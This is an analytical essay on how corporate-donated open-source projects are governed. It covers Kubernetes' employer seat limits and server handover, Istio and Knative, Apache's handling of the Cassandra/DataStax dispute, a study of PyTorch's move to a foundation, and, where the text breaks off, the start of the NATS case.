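Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2024 Steering Committee Election Results* (2024) shows Google with two seats again. The company therefore held as many seats as the rules allowed for at least five years after the committee reached its final size. It is hard to tell how many seats Google would have won without the limit. It employed many of the most active contributors, who were also voters, and only 377 people voted in 2019. A few dozen colleagues with similar preferences could have had a real effect on the results, even if nobody told them how to vote.

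Kubernetes' *Steering* page for late 2026 lists one member each from SUSE, Red Hat, Google, VillageSQL, DaoCloud, CoreWeave and Defense Unicorns. Since Kubernetes published *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025), Rita Zhang has moved from Microsoft to CoreWeave and Kat Cosgrove from Minimus to VillageSQL. Both kept their seats, which makes them independent in O'Mahony's sense, unlike the directors whom companies appoint to OpenStack's board.

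*Risk of excessive DE-CIX influence on PeeringDB* (Wodarek, 2026) offered the Kubernetes limit as a model for PeeringDB, a database that network operators use when they arrange connections with each other. In April 2026 its members were arguing about the influence of one internet exchange company, DE-CIX. Another participant, Barry O'Donovan, wanted no more than one director from any organisation. That limit would also remove the small veto that two colleagues have on the Kubernetes committee, but it would be hard for a young project that depends on two or three employers to follow.

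### Where the code gets approved

The steering committee's charter requires it to delegate all technical responsibilities to special interest groups, so the committee does not decide what goes into Kubernetes. Each group looks after one area, such as networking, storage or documentation. The election policy's limit on employers covers the steering committee and the three officers who run its elections, but not the leaders and maintainers of these groups.

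In 2017, candidates for the steering committee came from a much wider range of employers than the top-level approvers, who had final say over the code. Twenty people ran in the first committee election, one of them independent and the rest from thirteen organisations. Only two worked at Google, while seven of the eight top-level approvers were current or former Google employees. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because Hoole's count of approvers included people who had left Google and because the founding committee members, several of them approvers, could not run.

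Contributor counts make participation look broader. At the time of version 1.0, the project had more than 14,000 commits from 400 developers, and ADMIN Magazine's *News for Admins* named Red Hat, CoreOS, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and VMware among the outside companies. By its tenth anniversary in 2024, the project counted more than 88,000 contributors from over 8,000 companies. That total includes everyone who ever took part, even people who reported one fault and never came back, so it is a poor guide to who does the work now. Google and Red Hat have contributed the most over the project's life, but lifetime totals favour companies that were involved from the start.

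The groups' structure matters because a single company can dominate one part of a project, as happened in most of OpenStack's repositories. A company that supplies most of the approvers for Kubernetes' networking code has more influence over networking than a steering committee member does, whatever rules govern the committee.

The groups' leaders do change. In October 2023 the contributor newsletter Last Week in Kubernetes Development reported that three people had replaced Aaron Crickenberger and Tim Hockin, two long-serving Google engineers, as leaders of the group that looks after the project's infrastructure. Only one of the three, Benjamin Elder, was at Google.

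### Who runs the servers

That group's work gives it a kind of control that a trademark transfer does not cover. A project the size of Kubernetes needs machines to test each proposed change, build each release and serve downloads to users. Whoever administers those machines can delay a release by not fixing something, and in the worst case could alter what users download or cut off their access.

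The Kubernetes charter gives the steering committee authority over the project's resources, including its build and test systems, stores of finished software and domain names. But for the first years after the donation, the project ran mostly on Google's accounts, at Google's expense. In August 2018, three years after the donation was announced, Google promised $9 million in cloud credits over three years and began to hand the project's cloud resources over to community members. Contributors outside Google could then do work that only Google employees had been able to do.

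Moving downloads off Google's address took longer. Users fetched Kubernetes from k8s.gcr.io, and Google owns gcr.io (short for Google Container Registry). The project could not point that address at anyone else's servers, and users had written it into their configuration files. In February 2023, seven and a half years after Google gave Kubernetes away, users were only just moving to registry.k8s.io, an address under the project's own domain (Kubernetes Podcast, 2023). A small program behind the new address sends each request to either Google's storage or Amazon's.

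By October 2023 the project was also running some of its tests on Amazon's Kubernetes service. Some staging images (builds waiting for release) were still on Google Container Registry in January 2025, when Last Week in Kubernetes Development told contributors to move them because Google was closing the registry in March. The closure was a product decision that affected all of the registry's customers, but it also set a deadline for a project Google had donated almost a decade earlier.

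None of this means that Google used the servers to win an argument, and trying to would have damaged its own cloud business. Google was also paying for the servers, which few others had volunteered to do. The slow handover had more to do with the amount of tedious work involved. When a company donates a project, it makes sense to ask who runs the servers and holds the passwords, as well as who owns the trademark. In April 2024, three Kubernetes steering committee members, who worked at Cisco, VMware and Google, held the top-level accounts that the committee reserves for itself.

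### Istio and Knative

Google treated two later projects, Istio and Knative, differently. Istio, which it launched with IBM and the ride-hailing company Lyft in 2017, manages and secures traffic between the small programs that make up a large application. Knative, from 2018, runs programs on Kubernetes only when somebody needs them. Both were open source from the beginning, and competitors' engineers wrote some of the code for each. Many of those engineers expected the projects to follow Kubernetes into the CNCF.

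In October 2019 Google told Knative's contributors that it would not give the project to any foundation for the foreseeable future. In response to the strong reaction, the project's steering committee wrote an open letter, which Google published as *Knative governance update from the steering committee* (2019). The committee acknowledged "a lot of feedback" and promised to set out how contributors earn trust and responsibility.

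In July 2020, Google transferred the Istio trademark to the Open Usage Commons, a new organisation it had set up with several partners to hold the trademarks of open-source projects. IBM objected publicly, saying that Google had agreed at the outset to contribute Istio to the CNCF once the project was mature. Google could reply that the transfer had put the trademark beyond any one company's control, as a foundation would. But the Open Usage Commons dealt only with trademarks, so the transfer left open who would govern the project.

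At about the same time, Istio changed its steering committee to give companies nine seats in proportion to their contributions and let project members elect four more (Istio, *2020 Steering Committee Election Results*, 2020). Google, IBM (counted together with its subsidiary Red Hat) and Salesforce held the first nine. Istio still uses this system, recalculates the shares every year, and reserves the four elected seats for people whose companies received none of the nine (Istio, 2026).

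Istio gives companies votes in proportion to their contributions, whereas Kubernetes limits how many seats one company can hold, however much it contributes. To control Istio's thirteen-seat committee, a company would need seven seats. All seven would have to come from the nine contribution seats, because a company that holds those can't win elected ones, and it would have to make roughly 78 per cent of the contributions to get them. In Kubernetes, the same company would have two of seven seats. There is a case for Istio's method, because the people who do the work have to live with the decisions. But it gives a founding company the most power when others have just begun to contribute, which is when they most need protection.

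Knative came closer to the Kubernetes model. It adopted elections, limited each employer to two members, and has nearly the same provisions for job changes and takeovers.

Google eventually gave up both projects. The CNCF accepted Knative in March 2022 and Istio that September, more than five years after Istio's launch.

### Rules and rivals

The steering committee's rules helped spread power in Kubernetes, but other companies' commercial interest in the project also contributed a lot. Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and others came to sell Kubernetes to their customers, and they needed engineers who understood it and could get problems fixed. Google's competitors also hired some of the engineers who had built Kubernetes, whom a founding company usually keeps. By 2019, two of the steering committee's seven founders worked at Microsoft, two at Red Hat and one at VMware, and only two still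 worked at Google.

Istio also had well-funded rivals, yet Google kept it for five years. IBM had helped to found the project and paid engineers to work on it, but it could not make Google hand over the trademark, which Google owned. So strong competitors aren't enough to bring about a donation, but they can leave. In August 2020, a month after the trademark dispute, Microsoft announced a rival called Open Service Mesh and said it would donate it to the CNCF. In 2023, with Istio in the foundation, Microsoft's developers ended their own project and turned to Istio. The order of events is consistent with this kind of pressure having changed Google's mind, but Google has not said that it did, and it may simply have decided that the projects were ready.

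The rules mattered most in cases such as VMware's, where competition had concentrated the seats, and they matter less when there is nobody to fill the other seats. If one company paid nearly everyone who understood a protocol, an employer limit like that of Kubernetes would reserve five of seven seats for outsiders, but they would still depend on that company's engineers to carry out their decisions. The MCP maintainers have no such limit. Amazon and Microsoft could pay for their own engineers because their customers were paying for Kubernetes. Nobody sells MCP that way, although many companies sell products that use it.

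## Apache: votes for individuals, not companies

The Apache Software Foundation has no company seats at any level, whereas the largest paying members of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation each appoint a director to its board. Apache's rules treat all participants as individuals, regardless of who employs them. Contributors to the Apache web server set up the foundation in 1999, and it now hosts several hundred projects, including the database Cassandra. It was one of the four communities O'Mahony studied. In 2016, a dispute over Cassandra tested how well Apache's rules worked when one company employed many of the people with votes.

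### How a person earns a vote

A newcomer to an Apache project starts by sending in changes, which need approval from a committer (Apache's word for a maintainer). People whose work earns trust become committers. Some committers also join the project's management committee, which votes on releases and chooses new committers. The Apache Software Foundation gives each committee authority over its software and a lot of freedom to write its own rules. The foundation's members, who are individuals too, elect a nine-person board. The board creates projects and appoints their chairs but leaves technical decisions to the committees.

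Companies can sponsor the Apache Software Foundation and pay people to write code, but its policy on project independence allows "only individuals" to take part in governance. An engineer who changes jobs therefore keeps their vote, and the old employer can't appoint a replacement. Membership in MCP's governance also belongs to the person, while A2A's committee is made up of company representatives.

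The Apache Software Foundation's voting rules give each qualified voter a veto over code changes. A vote of minus one stops the change until the voter withdraws it, and nobody else can overrule it. A veto counts only if the voter gives a technical reason, for example that the change opens a security hole or slows the software down. Committees avoid voting on everything by using "lazy consensus", in which someone announces a plan and treats silence as agreement.

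Apache's veto helps outsiders block changes much more than it helps them get their own changes in. Suppose one company employs nine of a project's ten committee members. If the committee decided by majority, the tenth member would lose every contested vote. At Apache, that person can block a bad change alone. But the veto can't get a change written, and the other nine can use it against the tenth member's proposals. A veto needs only a technical reason, and an engineer who wants to protect an employer's product can often find one.

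### What the board can do

The independence policy allows the board to "apply extra scrutiny" to committees that people from one employer dominate, but it does not limit how many committee members may share an employer. Kubernetes instead set a fixed limit that applies automatically. Apache's method is easier on small projects, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem and deciding to act.

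Mark Thomas, who was on the board during the Cassandra dispute, wrote in the Apache Software Foundation's *Success at Apache* that committees usually correct outside influence themselves. If they don't, the officer in charge of trademarks or the board can step in. The board can ask for extra reports, approach managers at the company involved and replace the chair. According to the foundation's *Maintaining ASF Project Independence*, the board also keeps the lists of committee members and can correct them in rare cases.

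These powers cover names, offices and membership. The board can't make a company pay engineers to work on a project, and a company that feels badly treated can stop paying them.

### What a donated project has to show

Most donated projects first enter the Apache Incubator, where experienced volunteers teach them the foundation's methods. Before a project leaves the Incubator to become independent, its community usually votes on the move. The Incubator's committee then votes on whether to recommend it, and the board makes the final decision.

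The Apache Incubator graduation guide calls for at least three legally independent committers and no single company that is "vital to the success of the project". A more detailed guide on the Incubator wiki calls for at least three active members from different organisations on the project's own committee, and for no employer to dominate development or decisions. Both guides are advisory, and the Incubator's committee uses its judgement.

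The minimum of three organisations is easy to meet. A project with 30 committers meets it if 28 work for the donor and the other two work for two different companies. The requirement that no company be vital is harder to meet, because this project would lose 93 per cent of its committers if the donor left. That requirement also depends most on judgement.

The Incubator is stricter about assets. A candidate needs an approved name and at least one release that follows Apache's rules. It also has to move its code, mailing lists and website onto Apache's systems, where the foundation manages the passwords. Kubernetes users were still moving off Google's download address more than seven years after the donation. At Apache, that address would probably have been a problem much earlier.

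The Apache Incubator presents Pinot, a data-analysis system from LinkedIn, as a success. Pinot entered in October 2018, made its first Apache release in 2019, and attracted independent volunteers and contributors from Uber and StarTree. One success doesn't show that the Incubator caused the growth, since a useful product might have attracted the same people anyway. Comparing graduates with projects that didn't graduate would not settle the matter either, because the Incubator selects for contributor diversity, so its graduates should look more diverse even if diversity does nothing for survival.

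A project also has to pass the graduation test only once. Cassandra left the Incubator to become an independent Apache project in February 2010, but six years later the board was worried that one company controlled it.

### DataStax and Cassandra

Cassandra is a database that stores copies of data on many machines, so it keeps working when some of them fail. It began at Facebook, but DataStax became the main company behind it. DataStax sold an enhanced version called DataStax Enterprise, along with support and training. The company's co-founder and chief technology officer, Jonathan Ellis, had chaired the Apache project since its creation. Cantoni (2014) noted in *Joined DataStax Engineering Team* that many of the committers also worked for DataStax.

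The dispute became public in June 2016. According to BigDATAwire's *A Peek Inside DataStax’s New Cloud Strategy* (2016), foundation officials objected to DataStax's claims that it "controlled" parts of the database, especially the Java driver. Almost every user needs a driver, which lets a program connect to the database. DataStax developed the Java driver outside the Apache project, under an open licence. Ellis argued that community-run databases commonly leave drivers to separate projects. The officials also said they had asked the management committee to deal with misuse of Apache's trademarks, without result.

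*Cassandra*, the Apache Software Foundation's collection of board records on the project, contains the formal complaint. On 17 August the board recorded its "continuing concern" that the committee was not acting independently and that one company had "undue influence". The committee's representatives asked what exactly they should do. One director agreed to write a list, and another was to arrange a meeting with DataStax's senior managers.

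Ellis stepped down as chair that month. DataStax later said the foundation had requested it. On 22 August the committee gained four members, including Nate McCall, and then chose him as its new chair. The board appointed McCall on 21 September.

Most of the ten items on the list concerned the use of names and where the project held discussions. Committee members had to review Apache's trademark policy. The project's website and downloads, as well as DataStax's own pages, had to distinguish Apache's software from DataStax's. A DataStax award called "Cassandra MVP" became "DataStax MVP for Apache Cassandra". The project also had to stop holding discussions in places that Apache didn't archive. Apart from replacing the chair, nothing on the list dealt with how many DataStax employees could approve code.

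DataStax soon reduced its involvement. At the end of October it stopped sponsoring Planet Cassandra, a popular educational website. In its November report, the committee wrote that the company had moved resources to "more internal efforts", which left "something of a hole". Many DataStax employees still took part, and the committee called the company "a large benefactor of the project".

Accounts differ on how far DataStax withdrew. In an interview with Gutierrez (2017), Ben Bromhead of Instaclustr, a company that sells Cassandra services, referred to DataStax's "departure". A DataStax marketing director replied below the article that the company had not left, had written more than 85 per cent of the commits to date, and still employed the "lion's share of committers". Bromhead then corrected the claim, saying that DataStax had moved all its full-time Cassandra developers to the team for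 its commercial product. Both accounts could be right, since DataStax's engineers kept their rights in the Apache project while their employer paid them to work on something else.

It isn't clear that the board's intervention caused this. The timing suggests it, but a company selling an enhanced version of free software always has a reason to assign its engineers to the paid version. Ellis denied that DataStax's new cloud service, announced that November, was a response to the foundation. According to BigDATAwire, some observers thought the board had been right to break one company's dominance, while others thought it had punished a company that had taken good care of the project.

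### More committers, less work

The project's reports to the board let readers compare the number of people with rights to the work done. A ticket is a recorded bug or task.

| Report to the board | Tickets closed in the quarter | Committers | Management committee members |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 372 | 38 | 21 |
| February 2018 | 134 | 47 | 24 |
| November 2018 | 133 | 50 | 31 |
| November 2019 | 52 | 54 | 33 |
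| May 2020 | 217 | 55 | 34 |

Between November 2016 and November 2019, the number of committers rose by 42 per cent while the number of tickets closed per quarter fell by 86 per cent. Ticket closures fell quickly at first, to 190 a quarter by February 2017. McCall wrote then that development was slower than he would like and that the project was "still recovering from the pull out of a large commercial vendor". But five new committers joined that February alone, and Bromhead named Apple, Uber, Instagram and Netflix among the big users whose engineers were contributing more.

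Ticket counts are a crude measure, and not all of the decline was a loss. The project stopped adding features in late 2018 to concentrate on testing version 4.0, which reduced the number of tickets. The committee saw some benefit in having no vendor rush it. New versions of Cassandra had a reputation for being unreliable until their sixth round of fixes, and in February 2018 the committee said it would take as long as it needed with 4.0.

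Version 3.11.0 came out in June 2017, and that August the committee expected to release 4.0 in the next quarter, but version 4.0.0 didn't arrive until 26 July 2021. Most of the delay probably came from the loss of paid developers and the new emphasis on testing, but the records don't show how much each contributed. The project then recovered its pace, releasing 4.1 in December 2022 and 5.0 in 2024.

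The Java driver remained with DataStax for much longer. In 2018 the company changed its contributor terms, which prevented some Cassandra users from contributing to the driver. The committee persuaded DataStax to reverse the change, but the company refused a request to donate the driver. It offered to donate its drivers in 2020, and the Java driver moved to Apache around the end of 2023. Four more drivers had followed by February 2026, when IBM owned DataStax. Until the Java driver moved, the foundation owned Cassandra's name and code, but DataStax controlled a component that most Cassandra users needed.

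Where the foundation did own the asset, it could challenge a much larger company. In 2020 the committee persuaded Amazon to stop using the Cassandra name for a hosted database service, which became Keyspaces. The committee described Amazon as "amenable and gracious".

### Who the voters work for

Apache's model assumes that participants act for the project, and the Cassandra dispute provides some evidence that they did. One committer from outside DataStax, who ranked fourth by number of commits, said most of those commits had gone in without review by DataStax employees. When an outside engineer proposed a new way for the database to merge its files, committers asked for proof that it was better. Other large users adopted it, and it eventually replaced the existing method. The developers of a free search plugin that competed with one of DataStax's paid features said the company's committee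 members had always supported them.

All three had reasons to stay on good terms with the committee, and people it had driven away were less likely to join the discussion. One who did, a developer using the name splatch (2016), had wanted to modernise the way Cassandra was built, but the difficulties "pushed me away from even trying". This is one person's complaint about one project, and a community can be unwelcoming without serving a company's interests. Still, comments from people who stayed can't show how many others gave up.

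Motives are also hard to observe. An engineer who votes as their employer would like may sincerely agree, perhaps because the company hired people who shared its view of the software. A rule against voting on an employer's instructions doesn't prevent this. The Incubator's wiki guide asks participants to disclose commercial interests and not to let them influence votes, but nobody can check whether those interests influenced a vote.

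Individual membership protects a person's vote from their employer, but employers still influence a project by deciding how much paid time people spend on it. Suppose it takes 350 hours of good work to become a committer. Someone paid to work on the project for 35 hours a week gets there in ten weeks, while a volunteer with five spare hours a week needs seventy. Both meet the same standard, but a company that pays twenty engineers will soon have many more voters than a group of volunteers. In 2016, DataStax slowed the project by reducing the hours its engineers spent on it, even though they kept every right they had earned.

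People can also change employers without giving up their seats. Aaron Morton, who ran a Cassandra consultancy in New Zealand, joined the management committee in June 2016, just as the dispute began. His consultancy, The Last Pickle (2020), announced in March 2020 that it was joining DataStax. Someone at DataStax now held a seat that had belonged to an independent consultant, and Apache had no rule that automatically addressed the change. Under the Kubernetes policy, VMware probably lost a seat because of a similar series of moves.

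By May 2021 the committee had 35 members. Apple employed 38 per cent of them and DataStax 22 per cent, so employees of the two companies could together outvote everyone else. The committee called this "a healthy ratio". A Kubernetes-style limit of one third would have allowed Apple eleven members instead of about thirteen. Apple's interest differed from DataStax's, because Apple ran Cassandra for its own services and did not sell a competing version. It therefore had a reason to want the free version to work well, but not necessarily to build the features that smaller users needed.

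Concerns about DataStax also came back in 2023, when a board member commented that DataStax employees seemed to run the project's whole marketing group. The committee replied that people from other companies did most of the organising, and that it had administrator access to Planet Cassandra even though DataStax owned the web address.

In August 2024 the Cassandra committee told the board that the "vast majority" of contributions came from people whose employers paid them to work on the project full-time. It was considering changes to its governance or releases to reconcile their different incentives. Later that year it reported that companies were again changing how much of their employees' time they gave to Cassandra, but that this time other contributors had filled the gap and the work hadn't slowed down. By then Cassandra had 82 committers, more than twice as many as in 2016, and they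 worked for a wider range of employers.

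## PyTorch: what changed when Meta handed it over

PyTorch is a framework for building neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A researcher describes a network in ordinary code, and PyTorch calculates how to adjust it during training and runs the arithmetic on specialised chips. Meta released it as open source in 2017. Yue and Nagle report in *Igniting Innovation* (2025) that almost 70 per cent of machine-learning papers with published code use it.

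Unlike DataStax, which moved its engineers off Cassandra after the Apache board challenged its role, Meta gave up PyTorch by choice, in September 2022, and went on employing most of the people who run it. Yue, of Georgia Tech, and Nagle, of Harvard Business School, estimated the effect of the change in governance partly by comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow, a rival framework that Google kept. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no say in the study.

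### Meta's project

Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, measured who contributed code to three AI projects, each belonging to one company: PyTorch up to its donation, TensorFlow, and Transformers, a library from the start-up Hugging Face for downloading and adapting ready-made models. In all three, the host made about 80 per cent of the commits and outside companies about 20 per cent.

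Yue and Nagle credit Meta with 71 per cent of PyTorch's commits from the project's start to 2024, other companies with 18 per cent, and people with no known company with 11 per cent. Without that last group, Meta's share is about 80 per cent. Meta alone made more than half the commits, so PyTorch's elephant factor is one. Between April 2020 and September 2023, Meta's employees made 52,851 commits, and NVIDIA's, the largest outside group, made 4,028.

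Meta also controlled the last step of every change. Its products ran on the newest version of PyTorch, and the public repository was technically a copy of one inside the company. An outsider could write a change and get it reviewed, but only a current Meta employee could merge ("land") it into the official code. Yue and Nagle found that this was still the case in July 2024, almost two years after the donation.

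### A new board and the same maintainers

Meta and the Linux Foundation had discussed the move privately for more than two years. They agreed in principle in spring 2022 and then approached a handful of other companies. The Linux Foundation (2022) announced the PyTorch Foundation on 12 September, with AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA as founding members of its board. Google said in the same announcement that it would keep investing in its own frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX.

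IBM, Hugging Face, Graphcore, Intel, Lightning AI, Huawei and Snowflake joined the PyTorch Foundation's board in 2023, and Arm and Rebellions followed in 2024. All of them sell chips, cloud services or AI software, so none of the new members was a neutral party. In 2025 the foundation became an umbrella body for several projects. Mark Collier, a founder of OpenStack, is now its executive director, and the foundation says he will work closely with the board.

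The board handles money, membership and business strategy, while the maintainers still make the technical decisions. The Agentic AI Foundation divides authority the same way. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that the foundation took technical control of only one of the project's 77 repositories, the main one.

Meta's donation of PyTorch changed who owned the project and who paid for its events, but the same people kept the final say over the code. Under PyTorch's governance file, a small group of core maintainers can veto changes and settle disputes as they see fit. They also administer the project's GitHub account. If they can't agree, the lead core maintainer decides. The documentation for version 2.0, released in 2023, lists four core maintainers: Soumith Chintala, Edward Yang, Greg Chanan and Dmytro Dzhulgakov. All four were already maintainers in an older governance file.

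### What Yue and Nagle measured

The study follows 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. Yue and Nagle identified employers from GitHub profiles and email addresses, and manually checked everyone with more than 100 commits. They recorded whether each person made any commits each month, and how many.

The study divides the 42 months into three periods. The "transition" runs from April to September 2022, when some companies knew of the plan but the public did not. The table shows the share of each group that made at least one commit in an average month, calculated from the study's estimates.

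| Group | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers only | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| App developers and cloud providers only | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Outside companies as a whole became more active after the announcement, but the evidence is weak. Their share rose by about 3 percentage points more than that of people with no known company, and the margin of error includes no difference.

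After the handover, chip makers such as Intel, AMD and Apple became about twice as likely to contribute in a given month. App developers and cloud providers became slightly less active, but that decline could be chance. The paper reports increases of 47 per cent for chip makers and 26 per cent for outside companies overall, but it divides by the level after the handover. Relative to the level before, its estimates imply increases of about 103 and 35 per cent.

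Meta's participation jumped during the transition and then returned to roughly its earlier level. The September 2024 abstract that Nagle (2024) lists described Meta's decrease as "significant", while the April 2025 version describes it as "small". "Small" fits the estimates better. Measured from April 2020, the decline is not statistically significant. It becomes statistically significant if the comparison starts in May 2020 or later, because Meta's participation had been rising before the handover. Even measured from April 2021, the decline is only about 1.4 percentage points relative to people with no known company affiliation.

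Some of the decline may have had nothing to do with governance, since Meta laid off about 11,000 employees in November 2022. But Yue and Nagle found that some experienced Meta developers made their last commits shortly before the announcement, which suggests the company had planned to step back a little. Total participation in the project barely changed.

### Why chip makers and not app developers

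Yue and Nagle's explanation comes from contract economics. Suppose a chip company spends a year writing code that lets PyTorch run on its processors. The code has no other use. If one company controls PyTorch, it can drop support for those processors, or change PyTorch's internals so that the code stops working, after the chip company has already spent the money. A chip company that expects this will invest less. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and the remedy is to take such decisions away from the party that could exploit them.

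An app developer has less to fear than a chip maker. Its software uses the same commands as everyone else's, and PyTorch's owner can't change those without annoying all PyTorch users. In a dispute, the open licence would let the developer keep using the version it had. The licence was the same before and after September 2022, so any effect should come from control over PyTorch's future and should be larger for chip makers. Yue and Nagle made that prediction before turning to the results, and the data are consistent with it.

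NVIDIA was the only chip maker whose contributions fell. PyTorch fully supported only NVIDIA's graphics chips until March 2021, when it added support for AMD's in a test version. Yue and Nagle speculate that NVIDIA already had so much influence over PyTorch that it had little to fear from Meta. NVIDIA may even have lost some of that influence when other companies joined the board.

The study compares PyTorch with TensorFlow because the AI boom, rather than the foundation, might have drawn chip makers in. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the handover, which gave every chip company a reason to work on AI software, and the boom affected TensorFlow too. In PyTorch, the gap between chip makers and other outside companies moved by about 11.5 points in the chip makers' favour. In TensorFlow, it moved by less than 2. The difference of nearly 10 points is the study's best estimate of the handover's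 effect on chip makers.

Outside companies, including chip makers, seem to have worked alongside Meta's engineers rather than filling gaps Meta had left. Yue and Nagle divided the code into 158 areas and compared the six months before the transition with the six months after it. Outside companies' commits increased most in the areas where Meta's did.

### Doubts about the cause

The study covers one donation, which affected every PyTorch contributor at once. Yue and Nagle acknowledge that they have no unaffected group for comparison. Several details also fit their explanation poorly.

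Chip makers became more active during the transition, before the public announcement. Those without a seat on the first board, such as Intel and Apple, became about 10 percentage points more likely to contribute in a given month. Yue and Nagle have no record of which companies heard about the plan that spring, so it is unclear whether Intel and Apple were responding to it or to something else.

The effect is also weaker in the main repository, the only part of PyTorch where the foundation took technical control. When Yue and Nagle count only that repository, the estimate for chip makers drops from 9.8 points to 6.3, and there is no clear effect on the number of commits. They regard this as equivalent to the main result, because outsiders would have thought the handover covered everything. But almost all of Google's commits went to a separate repository that adapts PyTorch to Google's own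 chips. Some of the new work was therefore outside the main repository, where each company supported its own hardware, much as vendors did with OpenStack's plug-ins.

Seats on the board made little difference. After the handover, chip makers without a founding seat became about 15 percentage points more likely to contribute, and those with one about 5 points. This doesn't rule out Yue and Nagle's explanation, since a company could trust a board it did not sit on. Linux Foundation staff told the researchers that support for particular chips was the kind of question that came to the board. But the maintainers still made the technical decisions, and Meta still merged the changes. If fear of Meta had held chip makers back, a promise seems to have reassured them more than any new power over the code did.

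TensorFlow may also be a poor comparison, because it was already losing contributors. A chip company with a limited budget might have shifted spending from TensorFlow, which was losing users, to PyTorch, which was gaining them, regardless of who governed PyTorch. Yue and Nagle reply that only 29 people worked on both projects, but a company can shift its spending by hiring different people. The best comparison would be an equally popular, still-growing framework that its owner had kept, but none exists.

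The result still has some value despite these doubts. Chip makers, who had reason to distrust Meta as PyTorch's owner, did more work on the project after the handover and kept it up for a long time. For an agent protocol, the closest equivalents are companies that would have to build a product around one particular feature. Companies that only connect to a protocol are more like PyTorch's app developers, and the study gives no reason to expect a donation to attract them.

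### Who has the final say now

The group of core maintainers has grown since 2023. When PyTorch announced Alban Desmaison of Meta and Piotr Bialecki of NVIDIA as new members, five of the seven worked for Meta, one for NVIDIA, and one, Dzhulgakov, for Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. The announcement repeated that core maintainers have the final say on technical decisions in the main repository and keep their positions if they change jobs.

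Chintala's departure from Meta soon tested that rule. Fields's *PyTorch co-creator steps down from foundation, leaves Meta* reported that he was giving up the PyTorch leadership and his job. PyTorch (2025) still listed him as a core maintainer for a meeting that December. In January 2026 he became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by a former OpenAI executive, according to cioNetworks' *Thinking Machines Lab Names PyTorch Co-Creator as Chief Technology Officer* (2026). He formally remained PyTorch's lead until May, when the core maintainers voted to give Desmaison the position, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*.

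For several months, an executive at one of Meta's competitors had the formal right to break ties in a project that Meta depends on. This fits Apache's principle that people hold roles as individuals, whoever employs them. But the position then went to someone who had worked at Meta when he joined the core maintainers. Based on the employers listed in the earlier announcement and Chintala's move, Meta has four of the seven core maintainers, or four of six if Chintala also gave up his membership. The Kubernetes limit of one third would allow it two.

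PyTorch's core maintainers review nominations and appoint new members, and nobody outside the group has a vote, whereas Kubernetes contributors elect their steering committee. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) compares the written rules of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, a Chinese framework, and notes that PyTorch describes promotion to maintainer as based on merit. That description is probably sincere, but as at Apache, promotion on merit also favours whichever company pays the most people to work on the project full-time.

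Formal power over PyTorch has spread beyond Meta more slowly than the work on it has. Since Bialecki joined, Meta's share of the core maintainers has fallen from five in seven to about four in seven, because one maintainer changed jobs.

### What donors hope to get

Companies rarely explain publicly what they expect to lose by donating a project. To try to find out, Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 AI projects, including PyTorch, that companies and other organisations donated to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022. He read the presentations donors gave before the foundation accepted their projects and the blog posts they published afterwards. He also surveyed maintainers, receiving responses from 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

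Osborne sorted the motives into social, economic and technological, and distinguished individual developers' motives from their companies'. Developers wanted to give something back, build a reputation and get help with tasks such as marketing. Companies had more commercial aims.

| Company's aim | Respondents who called it important |
|---|---|
| Attract new contributors | 100% |
| Get more people to use the software | 88% |
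| Use the foundation's support services | 87% |
| Move to open governance | 81% |
| Improve the company's reputation | 75% |
| Speed up development | 69% |
| Influence industry standards | 63% |

With 16 answers, 63 per cent is ten people, so small differences in the table mean little. Osborne was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, although a British research council paid for the study. Respondents who had given their projects to the foundation may also have been inclined to speak well of it.

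Even so, the answers suggest that most donors do not expect to lose much influence. They wanted open governance mainly to bring in other companies. A maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool that started at Uber, explained that companies avoid contributing to projects that belong to possible competitors. Yue and Nagle describe a similar fear, which this maintainer had encountered in practice. A maintainer of ONNX-MLIR, which translates AI models into code for particular chips, described donation as giving up full control in return for outside help. He said the company would do the same work as before but expected "a community helping us achieve our own goals".

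A maintainer of Elyra, another machine-learning tool, said that all the projects he had seen "are still driven by the main inventors", and that open governance meant more people gave feedback. The promised outside help does not always arrive. A maintainer of Kedro, which a consultancy had donated, had rejected outside contributions that weren't good enough, and the Ludwig maintainer said that training newcomers costs the company time and money.

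No PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire, so Osborne's evidence on Meta's motives is second-hand. Several people from other projects guessed that Meta wanted to beat TensorFlow by making PyTorch the standard, and one called the donation "a death knell to TensorFlow". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in 2023, after the donation, that PyTorch's wide use had been "very valuable for us" because it helped Meta adopt outside research that used it. Meta gets that benefit however many board votes it has, so it gave up little by sharing them. Anthropic and Google gain in a similar way when other companies build tools that work with their models.

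Some donors expected to lose control, usually because they were about to lose it anyway. The Ludwig maintainer, who called the project his "baby", donated it when Uber reorganised and he was leaving, so that it would outlive his job and the company's interest in it.

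## NATS: a founder tries to take its project back

The messaging system NATS was an extreme case of inventors continuing to lead a project after donating it. In 2018 its founding company, Synadia, gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes, but kept doing nearly all the work on the server, the project's central program. In March 2025 Synadia asked for the project back. The foundation refused, and five weeks later the two sides settled.

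Programs use NATS to exchange messages by topic. A cooling unit in a data centre can publish its temperature under a topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives the reading, so the unit needs no list of recipients. The Stack's *We want it back* names AT&T, Walmart and Volvo among the users and counts more than 15,800 software projects that rely on NATS. Derek Collison created NATS in 2010 and is Synadia's chief executive.

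### The unfinished transfer

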